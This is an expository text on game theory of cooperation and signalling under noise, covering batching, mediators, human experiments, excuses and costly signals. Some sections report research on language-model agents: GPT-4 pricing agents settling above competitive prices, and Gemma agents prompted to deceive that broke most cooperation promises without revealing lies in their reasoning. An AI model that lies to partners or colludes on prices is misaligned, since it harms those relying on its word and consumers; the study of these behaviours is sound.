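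Suppose the agents receive their reports every four rounds and punish only if all four are bad. If both always cooperate, this happens with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If one defects once, the probability rises to 3 in 10,000. To deter a gain of 2 points, the punishment must take away 2/0.0002 = 10,000 points. Cooperating agents then lose an average of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 point every four rounds, instead of 1 point every round. The average loss per round falls to 0.25, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.75.

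In general, batches of k rounds divide the payoff lost to noise by k if the agents are very patient. One threat of punishment covers every round in the batch, because an agent that doesn't know how the other reports turned out must allow that this round's report could decide whether punishment follows. Defecting more than once is even less attractive, because two defections gain 4 points but lose 8 in expected punishment. If the agents saw the reports one by one, a single good report would remove the threat for the rest of the batch.

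This requires considerable patience. Losing 10,000 points is possible only if δ is about 0.9998, compared with 0.91 for a report every round, and longer batches require much more patience. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, calculate that with batches of 20 rounds, each lasting 0.15 seconds, players in their experiment would have to expect a game of more than 1,000 years. They point to a more practical rule, which punishes when more than half the reports in a long batch are bad. This rule still deters defection, rarely punishes cooperators, and works at ordinary levels of patience.

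Late information can help even agents that act continuously. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if firms see prices only after a fixed delay, they can alternate between restricting output and competing, with each period as long as the delay. The evidence from each period of restricted output arrives while they compete. The firms compete half the time but still earn more than they would without the delay. An independent survey published at fixed intervals would also work, since the firms could base punishment on the survey and ignore the price. When signals are clear, however, delay only gives a defector more time. Whether publishing data late helps or hinders cooperation therefore depends on how noisy the data are.

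### Signals that survive at high speed

The impossibility result also fails when the signals don't meet its conditions. For example, some signals arrive as sudden events, like the link failures that preserved about half of the gains from cooperation at any speed.

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, show that continuous noise is also harmless if defection makes the signal more erratic. Suppose defection in the fluctuating-price example changes not only the average but also the standard deviation of the random error, raising it by half. Even ignoring the change in the average, defection then makes a reading more than 3 standard deviations from the usual value in the suspicious direction about 17 times as likely, and a reading more than 4.5 standard deviations away about 400 times as likely. These ratios are the same for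 any period length. As the period shrinks, the agents can restrict punishment to more and more extreme readings, and the loss from false alarms disappears.

If defection makes the signal less variable, some but not all cooperation can survive. Cooperation vanishes only when defection leaves the variability exactly unchanged, so Fudenberg and Levine regard Sannikov and Skrzypacz's assumption as a knife-edge case. This matters because overloading a server could easily make its response times more erratic as well as longer. The result is less reassuring when an adversary knows how the test works, because Fudenberg and Levine's main player has only two actions, and they note that a player with more might find a mixture that leaves the variability unchanged. Their model also has one lasting player facing a series of short-lived ones, though it works much like the symmetric case with two lasting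 players.

Signals that identify individuals let the agents replace price wars with compensation, as the lysine producers did. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect most of this benefit to disappear at high speed if each firm's signal responds almost as strongly to the other firm's output as to its own. A limit on capacity can also identify the cheat. If neither firm can produce more than the monopoly quantity, they can take turns producing at full capacity, with the active firm handing its realised profit to the idle one. The active firm cannot overproduce, so it cannot have caused a low price, and the firms can earn the full monopoly profit.

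### A mediator with secret scores

*The Power of Communication* (Rahman, 2014) shows that firms in the same setting, with continuous noise and no cash payments, can sustain collusion if they communicate through a mediator such as a trade association. In one of the two schemes, the mediator privately tells each firm how much to produce in every period, usually half the monopoly quantity but occasionally more or less. The mediator also keeps a secret score for each firm, which moves up or down by a small step after each price. Whether a high price raises or lowers a firm's score depends partly on what the mediator told the other firm to produce.

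Rahman chooses these rules so that a firm's score has no tendency to rise or fall while the firm obeys its instructions, but drifts upward if the firm departs from them in any way. At the end of a long block of time, the mediator reveals the instructions, and a firm whose score has passed a threshold loses some of its future profit. This solves the problem with waiting, because a firm sees every price immediately but can't work out its own score without knowing the other firm's instructions. It therefore never knows during the block that it is safe from punishment.

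Sufficiently patient firms can come close to full collusion this way, even if they act almost continuously. The scheme cannot deter arbitrarily small deviations, so Rahman assumes that firms can depart from their instructions only by some minimum amount. It also fails when the demand curve is a straight line, because extra output then affects the price in the same way whatever the other firm produces. The firms can do without the mediator if they tell each other, after each block ends, what they had intended to produce.

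In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) study a related model where each firm sees only its own sales. They find conditions under which firms can come close to perfect collusion by exchanging free messages, but cannot come close without them.

### Do people respond to the length of the period?

The argument against speed is much less intuitive than the argument for it, so people might not behave as the theory predicts. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the theory on 96 students in Tilburg. Two players each produced 3 or 4 units, and the price was 12 minus their total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. On average, this gave the standard payoffs, with producing 3 units as cooperation. Players saw the prices but not each other's output. They could change their output every period,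 every second period or every third, and each played seven games against different partners.

The experimenters chose the numbers so that cooperation is an equilibrium only with two-period decisions, because the evidence is too weak with one-period decisions and cheating is profitable for too long with three-period decisions. The table shows their results and those of the published version, *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019), which updates the first figures and adds a treatment in which players could chat for two minutes before each game.

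| Players can change output every | 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the game continues after each decision | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Chance needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.756 |
| Cooperation, 2012 version | 24.7% | 25.4% | 20.5% |
| Cooperation, 2019 version without chat | 27.7% | 24.1% | 22.9% |
| Cooperation, 2019 version with chat | 70.1% | 73.9% | 66.0% |

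In the first version, the differences between treatments were too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the theory came from how behaviour changed with experience. Players with one-period decisions cooperated most in the early games, as if only the familiar advantage of speed mattered. Cooperation then declined with one-period and three-period decisions, but not with two-period decisions, where cooperating became more profitable over time. By the last two games, players with two-period decisions cooperated most, but their lead over those with one-period decisions could still have been due to chance.

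This support became weaker with more data. In the 2019 version, cooperation without chat gradually fell to a low level in all three treatments, with no meaningful differences between them. With chat, the raw averages again did not differ significantly. Games with two-period decisions lasted longer by chance, and after adjusting for this, Bigoni and colleagues found that cooperation was 11 percentage points lower with one-period decisions than with two-period decisions, and 13 points lower with three-period decisions. These differences are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the effect of chat, which roughly tripled cooperation in every treatment, including the two where theory rules out cooperation.

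The second row of the table, which follows from the same calculation the experimenters used, suggests another reason for caution. All three treatments lie within 0.02 of the line between possible and impossible cooperation, so a player who slightly overestimated the one-period game's chance of continuing would have found cooperation worthwhile. An experiment with larger differences in speed would test the theory more fairly and might well find a larger effect.

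The chats are perhaps better evidence that people understand the problem. Players discussed being lenient, for example by not punishing a single low price, in 18.5 percent of chats with one-period decisions, 9.5 percent with two-period decisions and 4.8 percent with three-period decisions. They worried about false alarms most in the one-period treatment, where these were the main danger. In the two faster treatments, pairs that talked about leniency also cooperated for longer.

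Evdokimov and Rahman tested whether delaying information helps players cooperate, and their result contradicts the theory. At the University of Minnesota, 248 students played a prisoner's dilemma with a new round every 0.15 seconds. A shared signal was good with probability 3/4 if both players cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. Mutual cooperation paid each player 15 points per round. In theory, noise limits each player to an average of 10 points per round if the signal appears at once, but the limit rises to more than 14.5 if players see the signal only in batches of 100 rounds. In the experiment, delaying the signal lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points from roughly 56 percent. Players who could announce their plans to each other cooperated about 11 percentage points more, and without delay they earned more than the theoretical limit.

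Most of the harm from delay was already present in the players' opening moves, so they seem to have been less willing to start cooperating when they knew they would see no signals for 15 seconds at a time. They may have disliked being unable to check on a partner, despite the statistical advantages of a larger sample. A further treatment slowed the game to one round per second without changing the signal's accuracy or the chance of another round. It made no significant difference, so the players were apparently not limited by time to think. The benefits of batching evidence therefore remain theoretical, at least for human players.

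### What pricing algorithms do

Algorithms that learn by trial and error can collude even when their evidence is noisy. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) had programs play a version of Green and Porter's market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that gradually estimates how much each action earns in each situation. Given enough time to learn, they restricted output without being told to and without communicating. They also learned to start price wars after prices fell, whether a rival or a demand shock had caused the fall. These price wars were harsh at first and then faded. Noise alone therefore does not rule out collusion. This result is compatible with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's argument, which concerns firms that divide the same stream of information into ever shorter periods.

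Noise also affects algorithms that don't track their rivals. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers whose programs experiment with prices and treat the market as if no competitor were reacting. When sales data are informative, the experiments become synchronised, so each seller tends to try a high price when the other does, loses few customers, and concludes that high prices are safe. Prices can then rise as high as the monopoly level. When the data are noisy, the experiments are no longer synchronised and prices settle at the competitive level. A price that lasts a minute produces far less sales data than one that lasts a day, so faster experiments should push such sellers towards competition, unless they have enough customers to make even a minute informative. This mechanism differs from Sannikov and Skrzypacz's because these programs neither detect nor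 punish cheating.

Many online sellers can read each other's prices directly, so the results on clear signals apply to them. The advantage that Brown and MacKay found for faster sellers depends on this visibility, as do the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where pricing agents built on GPT-4 saw past prices and soon settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went, and their written reasoning suggests that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. An agent that avoids price cuts for this reason may also be less likely to start a price war over a single bad reading. With noisy data, this would reduce its false alarms, but a rival that noticed the pattern could offer secret discounts at little risk.

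## Free messages after a mistake

An agent that defects by mistake could tell its partner so. If the partner believes it, neither has to retaliate and no feud starts. Such a message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly change either agent's payoff or commit either one to anything. But an agent that defected on purpose would send the same message.

Suppose a tit-for-tat player accepts an excuse with probability a and otherwise retaliates. If every defector offers the excuse, this player behaves exactly like a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives with probability a. In the standard game, a therefore can't exceed 1/3 without making deliberate defection worthwhile, the same limit as without messages. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, note more generally that when both players see the same signals, free messages add no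 new equilibria among strategies that depend only on what both have seen.

### When a free message can inform

A free message can still be informative if the sender has no reason to lie. At the start of a repeated game, many equilibria are possible, and a proposal to cooperate helps two agents settle on the same one. A patient agent whose partner plays grim trigger earns more by keeping its promise than by breaking it, so its proposal is probably sincere.

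Messages can also help when each agent sees only its own signal. After an observation error, the agent that seemed to defect doesn't know about it, so the useful message comes from the agent that saw the apparent defection. But that agent might invent a defection if punishing raises its payoff, or hide one if punishing lowers it.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, construct an equilibrium in which neither player gains by cheating or by lying about the other. In their game, mutual cooperation pays each player 27 points on average and mutual defection 19, while a lone defector gets 35 and its partner 3. After each round, both players report what they saw, and one report is selected at random. If that report accuses the other player of defecting, both defect for one round, or with about 5 percent probability for two, and then the accused cooperates while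 the accuser defects. The accused's own account of what happened is ignored. The accuser gets 19 and then 35, and the possible extra round of defection makes this worth exactly as much as continued cooperation, so the accuser gains nothing by lying. The accused gets 19 and then 3, which is enough to deter cheating. With δ at 0.8 and signals that are wrong 10 percent of the time, both players average about 25.9 points per round.

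When agents can talk, they can agree to skip a punishment that hurts them both, and an agent that expects this has less reason to cooperate. The scheme also avoids this problem, because the accuser loses nothing by punishing and so has no reason to agree to skip it.

### Claims of good intentions

Arechar and colleagues tested a simple excuse on 312 people in Nottingham. As in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. In half the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages, which amounted to "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The partner saw this claim together with the move that took effect. The table shows how often players intended to cooperate.

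| Benefit-cost ratio | Messages | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 39% | 25% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | No | 47% | 33% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 44% |

Messages helped at a ratio of 2, where simple cooperative equilibria exist even without them. They did not help at 1.5, where simple trigger strategies cannot sustain cooperation. They may have done harm at that ratio, although the drop could be due to chance.

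The difference arose because players meant to defect much more often at the lower ratio, not because defectors lied more often. At both ratios, players who intended to cooperate almost always said so, and about 40 percent of those who intended to defect made the same claim, so the claim was about 2.5 times as likely from a cooperator as from a defector. Given the error rate, only about 4 percent of all defections were accidents at the lower ratio, compared with about 10 percent at the higher one. Among defections that came with a claim of good intentions, the shares were 8 and 24 percent. An excuse therefore deserves some attention in a cooperative population but almost none in an uncooperative one, even if defectors lie equally often in both.

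The players seemed to understand that they should limit how often they forgave. At a ratio of 2, if a partner had cooperated in the previous round and then defected while claiming to have meant well, 52 percent forgave the defection. If the partner admitted to defecting on purpose, 29 percent did. If the partner had also defected in the previous round and given the same excuse, only 16 percent did. Refusing to accept the excuse twice in a row rarely hurts honest players, because two consecutive accidents happen only once in 64 pairs of rounds, but it quickly stops a persistent liar.

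Players who lied still earned more than others when cooperation was hard to sustain. At a ratio of 1.5, players who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points per round, while the others earned 0.24. At a ratio of 2, players who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, while the rest earned 0.85. Arechar and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment in which the computer revealed each player's true intention. Revealing intentions raised cooperation even where free messages did not, so the problem was evidently that players couldn't verify the messages.

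### Talking once or talking throughout

Dvorak and Fehrler ran an experiment with 458 students in Konstanz that used free chat instead of a choice between two fixed messages. Some pairs could not chat, some could chat for two minutes before the game, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Signals were wrong 10 percent of the time, and payoffs depended on the signals. Depending on the treatment, players saw their partner's actual move, both players' signals, or only their own signal about the partner. The results in the table come from the working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), and all figures are in percentage points.

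| | Partner's move | Both signals | Own signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cooperation from one chat | 53 | 39 | 44 |
| Fall over 11 rounds after one chat | 10 | 31 | 35 |
| Fall over 11 rounds with repeated chats | 0 | 8 | less than 1 |

One conversation was almost enough to sustain cooperation between players who could see what their partners did. Players who saw only signals started out equally cooperative but drifted into defection unless they could keep talking. Most pairs had agreed to cooperate without deciding how to respond to a bad signal, so they had to decide when the first one came.

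Repeated chats also helped players stop defecting against each other. Without chat, players in the last three games who had defected and seen a defection returned to cooperation 8 percent of the time if both signals were public and 4 percent if signals were private. A single chat raised these rates to 14 and 7 percent, but repeated chats raised them to 34 and 37 percent.

The chats worked mainly by letting players compare what they had seen. When a bad signal interrupted a cooperative history in the private treatment, 64 percent of those who received it told their partner about it, about 17 percent proposed that both cooperate, and 14 percent accused the partner of cheating. Players rarely made excuses, with only about 4 percent attributing the signal to chance, and nobody apologised.

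Claims of innocence were nevertheless informative. Among players whose move had produced a bad signal, 30 percent of those who had cooperated said so. Only 3 percent of defectors made this claim when signals were public, and 8 percent when they were private. The claim was therefore ten times as likely to come from a cooperator as from a defector with public signals and almost four times as likely with private ones, compared with 2.5 times in Nottingham. One possible reason is that the Nottingham players had to claim something, whereas a defector in a chat can change the subject. But the games and participants also differed.

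If repeated messages help by clearing up uncertainty about past moves, they should add little when past moves are certain. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the same payoff structure without noise, mostly with people playing against GPT-5.2. A single chat before the game raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 percent. The model nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was also little damage for later messages to repair.

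### Language-model agents with three personas

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied messages between language-model agents in a noisy game. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Pairs played for 30 rounds with the textbook payoffs, and the software reversed 10 percent of their intended moves. The agents knew from the prompt that players sometimes take unintended actions, but not the error rate or the length of the game.

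Each agent had one of three personas. A neutral agent received no instructions about its motives. A benevolent agent was told to care about its partner's payoff as much as its own and to have no wish to deceive. A deceptive agent was told that it should care more about its own payoff and could consider misleading its partner. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read the sentence before choosing its own next move.

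In one game without messages, one of two neutral agents defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". One then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

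After mutual defection, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14) to 22 percent (18 to 27) across all games. Even with messages, a neutral agent usually kept defecting.

Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84 percent. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89 percent of the rounds in which they defected and 75 percent of those in which they cooperated, so their promises were, if anything, a slight sign of defection. Their written reasoning did not reveal the lies. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated broken promises from honest ones perfectly, but the test included only 25 honest ones. An agent's owner might be able to use such a classifier, but a partner that sees only the messages could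 not.

But partners could see the deceptive agent's moves and stop cooperating. With messages, a deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points per round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful personas became more common. A population of deceptive agents could survive without messages in 26 percent of the resampled results, but deceptive agents died out when messages were allowed.

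### Why a deceiver does better in a group

The result reversed in a four-agent game. In each round, every agent either harvested apples, which the harvesters shared equally, or cleaned waste, which earned it nothing. If fewer than two agents cleaned, waste built up and eventually reduced the harvest. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceiver | Each of the others |
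|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Messages roughly doubled the deceiver's earnings and cut everyone else's by more than a third. The deceiver promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often than they did without messages, which increased the total harvest, but the deceiver took more than the increase.

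In a two-player game, an agent that catches its partner lying can defect, and only the liar suffers. In the group, an agent can punish the deceiver only by cleaning less, which also hurts the two innocent agents. Green and Porter's firms face a similar difficulty when a price war is their only punishment. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also blame anonymity, since nobody in a group has a particular duty to expose a cheat. But the prompt listed every agent's past moves under its own label, so the others had the evidence to identify the deceiver but no way to exclude it from the harvest.

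These results come from one small model, and larger models may handle both mistakes and lies differently. The deceptive agent's instructions invited it to mislead, so the 84 percent figure reflects how it followed a script and is weak evidence of how often a model would lie unprompted. A more capable deceiver would probably keep most of its promises and lie only when it stood to gain most, which would make it harder to catch. The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28 percent of rounds without messages and 33 percent with them, so the study doesn't show how messages work between agents that reliably want to cooperate.

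### Whether the message arrives in time

An explanation prevents retaliation only if the other agent reads it before retaliating. In all of these experiments, the game paused for messages. Gemma agents always read the latest message before their next move, and the Konstanz students had 40 seconds to talk before each round. Anwar and Georgalos allowed 40 seconds per round for chats between people and 120 for chats with GPT-5.2, to account for the model's response times.

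Suppose two tit-for-tat agents move once a second, and writing, sending and reading a message takes six seconds. After a mistake, they lose an average of half a point each per round until the message takes effect, or about 3 points each. If they move 100 times a second, they lose about 300 points each over 600 rounds. If 1 percent of moves are errors, they also make about a dozen new mistakes in the meantime, so the message must identify which move it refers to, and explaining that move may no longer be enough to end the retaliation.

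The wronged agent could wait for an explanation before retaliating. This gives a deliberate defector more time to profit, just as a reporting delay does, but the effect is often small. By the earlier inequality, two agents that expect to deal with each other for 100 minutes could wait over an hour and still deter defection if they see moves clearly. A six-second wait matters only if another few seconds of defection could do lasting damage.

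Agents can save time by agreeing on a short code for "unintended" and sending it along with the move. The Nottingham players, who had only two messages to choose from, took 1.8 seconds on average to decide. But a code works only if the sender already knows about its mistake. After an observation error, the agents need at least two messages, because the accused agent has nothing to explain until the other one reports what it saw.

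## Costly signals seen through noise

An excuse is not very convincing when the sender gives up nothing to make it, because a deliberate defector can make it too. An agent can be more convincing by doing something that would leave an insincere agent worse off. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed this idea for job applicants. If able people find it easier to get a degree, the degree can show an employer that they are able, even if they learned nothing useful.

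Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* uses numbers for workers that also suit automated agents. Suppose an agent wants a partner to open a server to it, and gaining the partner's trust is worth 1 point. A sincere agent will keep to the agreed limits, while an insincere one will overload the server. Before the partner decides, the agent can set aside some of its own computing capacity. Each unit set aside lowers a sincere agent's payoff by half a point and an insincere agent's by a full point, because the insincere agent needs the capacity for its attack.

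If the partner trusts only agents that set aside s units, a sincere agent does so when s/2 ≤ 1, and an insincere agent refuses when s ≥ 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore produces a separating equilibrium, in which the two types behave differently and the partner can tell them apart. In general, if trust is worth W and a unit costs a sincere agent c and an insincere agent C, the types separate when

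W/C ≤ s ≤ W/c.

Only sincere agents will send a signal if its cost falls within a certain range, which exists only if the signal costs insincere agents more than sincere ones. Below that range, both types would send the signal, so it is no more informative than a free message.

There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which the partner ignores the signal and neither type sends it. This can be better for everyone. In Autor's version, employers pay less able workers 1 and able workers 2 if they can tell them apart, and otherwise pay everyone the average. If 80 percent of workers are able, everyone earns 1.8 when nobody gets a degree. If the able workers get degrees, they earn 2 but spend at least 0.5 on studying, and the others earn 1.

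Language models can weaken a signal by making it easy for everyone to produce. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that the models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, and so made the letters less informative. The better letters did not bring more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. An agent that sends a long, careful report to prove its good faith faces the same difficulty, since an insincere agent can write one just as easily.

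### Sinking a cost or tying one's hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to show that it is prepared to fight. It can sink a cost by spending resources it can't recover, for instance to move troops. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning.

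An automated agent could commit itself to retaliating by leaving a deposit with a third party, who keeps it if someone attacks the agent and it fails to retaliate. Suppose retaliating would lose the agent 3 points and gain it nothing. It would not retaliate without a deposit, but it would with a deposit of 4 points. If a potential attacker knows this and holds back, the agent keeps its deposit and loses nothing by making the threat. If it had burned the 4 points instead, they would be gone whatever happened and it would still have no reason to retaliate, so a sunk cost can only reveal a willingness to fight that the agent already had.

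In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either device. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made backing down more damaging will fight over some challenges that would otherwise have ended in retreat.

Real signals often combine the two. Mobilising an army costs money regardless of the outcome, and it also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of victory. Slantchev (2005) shows in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing can be part of an equilibrium when a signal has both effects.

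*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two devices. Installment costs are future expenses that the sender will bear in any case, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by carrying out its threat or promise. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible than a free one even when they were low, while sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did so only when they were high.

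The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), applied all four devices to AI policy. Its examples include public promises to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs) and investment in more interpretable models (reducible costs). Such a step is informative only if it meets Spence's condition. A testing facility might not, because a company that meant to break its promises might still build one if it also improved the company's products. CSET adds that signals can be noisy and sometimes confuse their audience.

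### How noise changes the price of trust

Suppose the partner in the server example measures the capacity an agent has set aside with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of σ units. A third of agents are sincere, and the partner trusts an agent if the reading makes the agent more likely than not to be sincere. The table shows the equilibrium in which sincere agents signal, where one exists.

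| Noise (σ) | Units a sincere agent sets aside | Chance of trust, sincere | Chance of trust, insincere | Partner judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 98% | 24% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 95% | 21% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 92% | 3% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 88% | 5% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 83% | 6% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.29 | 77% | 8% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Above a noise level of 0.3, more noise raises the cost of the signal needed to earn trust. The partner needs a higher reading before it trusts an agent, and a sincere agent has to add a margin in case the error goes against it. At 0.7, the signal costs so much and fails so often that sincere agents stop sending it. The partner then trusts nobody, which is the right decision for the two thirds of agents that are insincere.

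The first two rows are more surprising, because the partner makes more mistakes when it can measure more precisely. Suppose σ is 0.1 and insincere agents never set anything aside. Any reading above about 0.24 then indicates a sincere agent, so sincere agents set aside only 0.44 units. But an insincere agent can then get a 95 percent chance of trust by giving up 0.4 points, so it imitates them. Imitation forces sincere agents to set aside more, and in equilibrium they set aside almost 1 unit. At that level, insincere agents do equally well whether or not they imitate, and they imitate a quarter of the time. With more noise, sincere agents need a wider safety margin, so an imitator would have to give up more than trust is worth to it.

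*Noisy signaling* (De Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) derived a similar pattern for a noisy version of Spence's model and tested it in the laboratory. In theory, better-type senders who want to stand out must spend more as noise increases, and participants did. A separating and a pooling equilibrium both exist at intermediate and high noise, and participants tended to move from separating to pooling as noise increased. The 2009 working paper of the same title adds that a pooling equilibrium exists at every level of noise.

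At low noise, the experiment contradicted the theory. No separating equilibrium exists if the receiver starts out pessimistic about the sender, for much the same reason as in the first two rows of the table, but participants separated anyway and kept doing so. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people form beliefs from experience, imitate others and repeat what has worked. As with exploiting lenient opponents, a program might find the cheap imitation that participants overlooked, which could end the separation.

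Senders are also reluctant to pay when a free message might work. In *Money talks?* (2011), the same three economists let participants send free messages, burn money, or do both. The sender knew a number t between 0 and 10. The receiver chose a number and wanted it to equal t, while the sender wanted it to equal t + b. Each player lost the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they preferred.

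For the receiver to learn every t exactly from burned money alone, a sender must burn 2bt points. With b = 1, the average sender then loses 11 points. The average loss would be only 9.3 if the receiver learned nothing and always chose 5, and it is 4.1 in the most informative equilibrium with free messages. Participants mostly relied on free messages. As the conflict of interest grew, senders with high numbers began to burn money to support their claims, but far less than 2bt. Receivers still found these claims more credible, so burning less than the full amount can help when the receiver is a person.

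### What the receiver can do, and what the sender wants

Some theorists find that noise destroys separation, while others find that it guarantees it. These conclusions seem opposed mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the choices and preferences of the two sides.

Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, studied receivers with only two choices, such as trusting or refusing. Without noise, such games have a continuum of equilibria. When the receiver may slightly misperceive the signal, often only one of them survives. In any that survives, the receiver sometimes makes a choice it would regret if it knew the sender's type. In the server example, the share of insincere agents that win the partner's trust approaches 25 percent as σ approaches zero, even though there is an equilibrium without noise in which that share is zero.

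In *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2014), the receiver can adjust its response by degrees, as when a partner decides how much access to grant. Suppose sincere agents set aside 1 unit, insincere agents set aside none, and σ is 0.1. A reading of 0.9 is almost as convincing as a reading of 1, so a sincere agent gains by cutting its signal to 0.9 and saving 0.05 points. Once the noise is small enough, the same argument applies to any positive signal, so the only equilibrium that remains is the one in which everyone sends the minimum signal. Bilancini and Boncinelli conclude that a public authority that spent money on making signals clearer might waste it or even make matters worse.

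Their test is strict, however, because it requires exactly the same behaviour to remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently small level of noise. Carlsson and Dasgupta require only that the noisy game have some equilibrium close by. The server example would fail the stricter test too, because sincere agents change their signal slightly whenever σ changes, yet the signal still conveys a good deal of information. The result therefore gives more reason to expect senders to adjust to the noise than to stop signalling.

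Noise has the opposite effect in Jeitschko and Normann (2009), *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*. The senders are workers who choose how much effort to put into a test. If nobody were watching, a suitable worker would choose an effort of 50 and an unsuitable one would choose 40. A worker who departs from this preferred effort loses points equal to half the square of the distance. A manager then decides whether to hire the worker, and being hired earns either type 100 points.

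Suppose two thirds of workers are suitable. Without noise, both types choose an effort of 50 in the equilibrium that Jeitschko and Normann consider most plausible, and the manager hires everyone. With noise, slightly more effort always improves a worker's chance of being hired, and the first bit of extra effort barely reduces the worker's payoff. Both types therefore exceed their preferred effort, but their preferred efforts differ and so do the amounts they add. They never choose the same effort, so the only equilibrium is separating. Pooling can survive in the model of de Haan and colleagues because both types would prefer not to signal at all and even the smallest signal meaningfully reduces their payoff.

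Jeitschko and Normann tested their predictions on 160 people in Bonn, who played 40 rounds with changing partners and took turns in the two roles. In half the sessions, the computer added a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to the effort the manager saw. The table compares the predicted and actual differences in average effort between suitable and unsuitable workers in the last 20 rounds.

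| Share of suitable workers | Noise | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | No | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| 1/3 | Yes | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| 2/3 | No | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2/3 | Yes | 6.0 | 5.8 |

When most workers were suitable, noise increased separation, as predicted. The increase was statistically significant but much smaller than the theory implied, because participants never fully pooled without noise. Workers also chose more than their preferred effort more often with noise (63 percent of cases) than without it (48 percent). The equilibrium generally described behaviour better with noise than without. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that people make errors with or without noise, and a model with noise allows for hiring mistakes that the noiseless model rules out.

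An automated agent's partner can still learn something from its behavior despite noise if a sincere agent would behave differently from an insincere one even if nobody were watching. If the signal is a pure expense, like burned money, both sides can end up ignoring it.

### Less time to read the signal

As with the fluctuating price, a receiver with less time to react gets a noisier estimate. If it averages n readings whose errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error of the average has standard deviation σ/√n. When readings arrive at a steady rate, cutting the reaction window to a quarter of its length therefore doubles that standard deviation.

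In the server example, such a cut could raise σ from 0.3 to 0.6. A sincere agent would then have to spend 0.65 points instead of 0.48, and would still fail to win the partner's trust 23 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. If σ started at 0.4, the same cut would raise it to 0.8 and end signalling. These effects of speed are an inference, because de Haan and colleagues varied the noise directly, and neither they nor Jeitschko and Normann varied the time available to read a signal.

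The inference also has exceptions. If σ starts at 0.1, a window a ninth as long raises it to 0.3, and the partner's judgement improves because insincere agents stop imitating. In Jeitschko and Normann's model, faster decisions can make signals cheaper while making them less informative. If half of the workers are suitable, solving their equations gives an extra effort for both types of

100/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−12.5/σ²).

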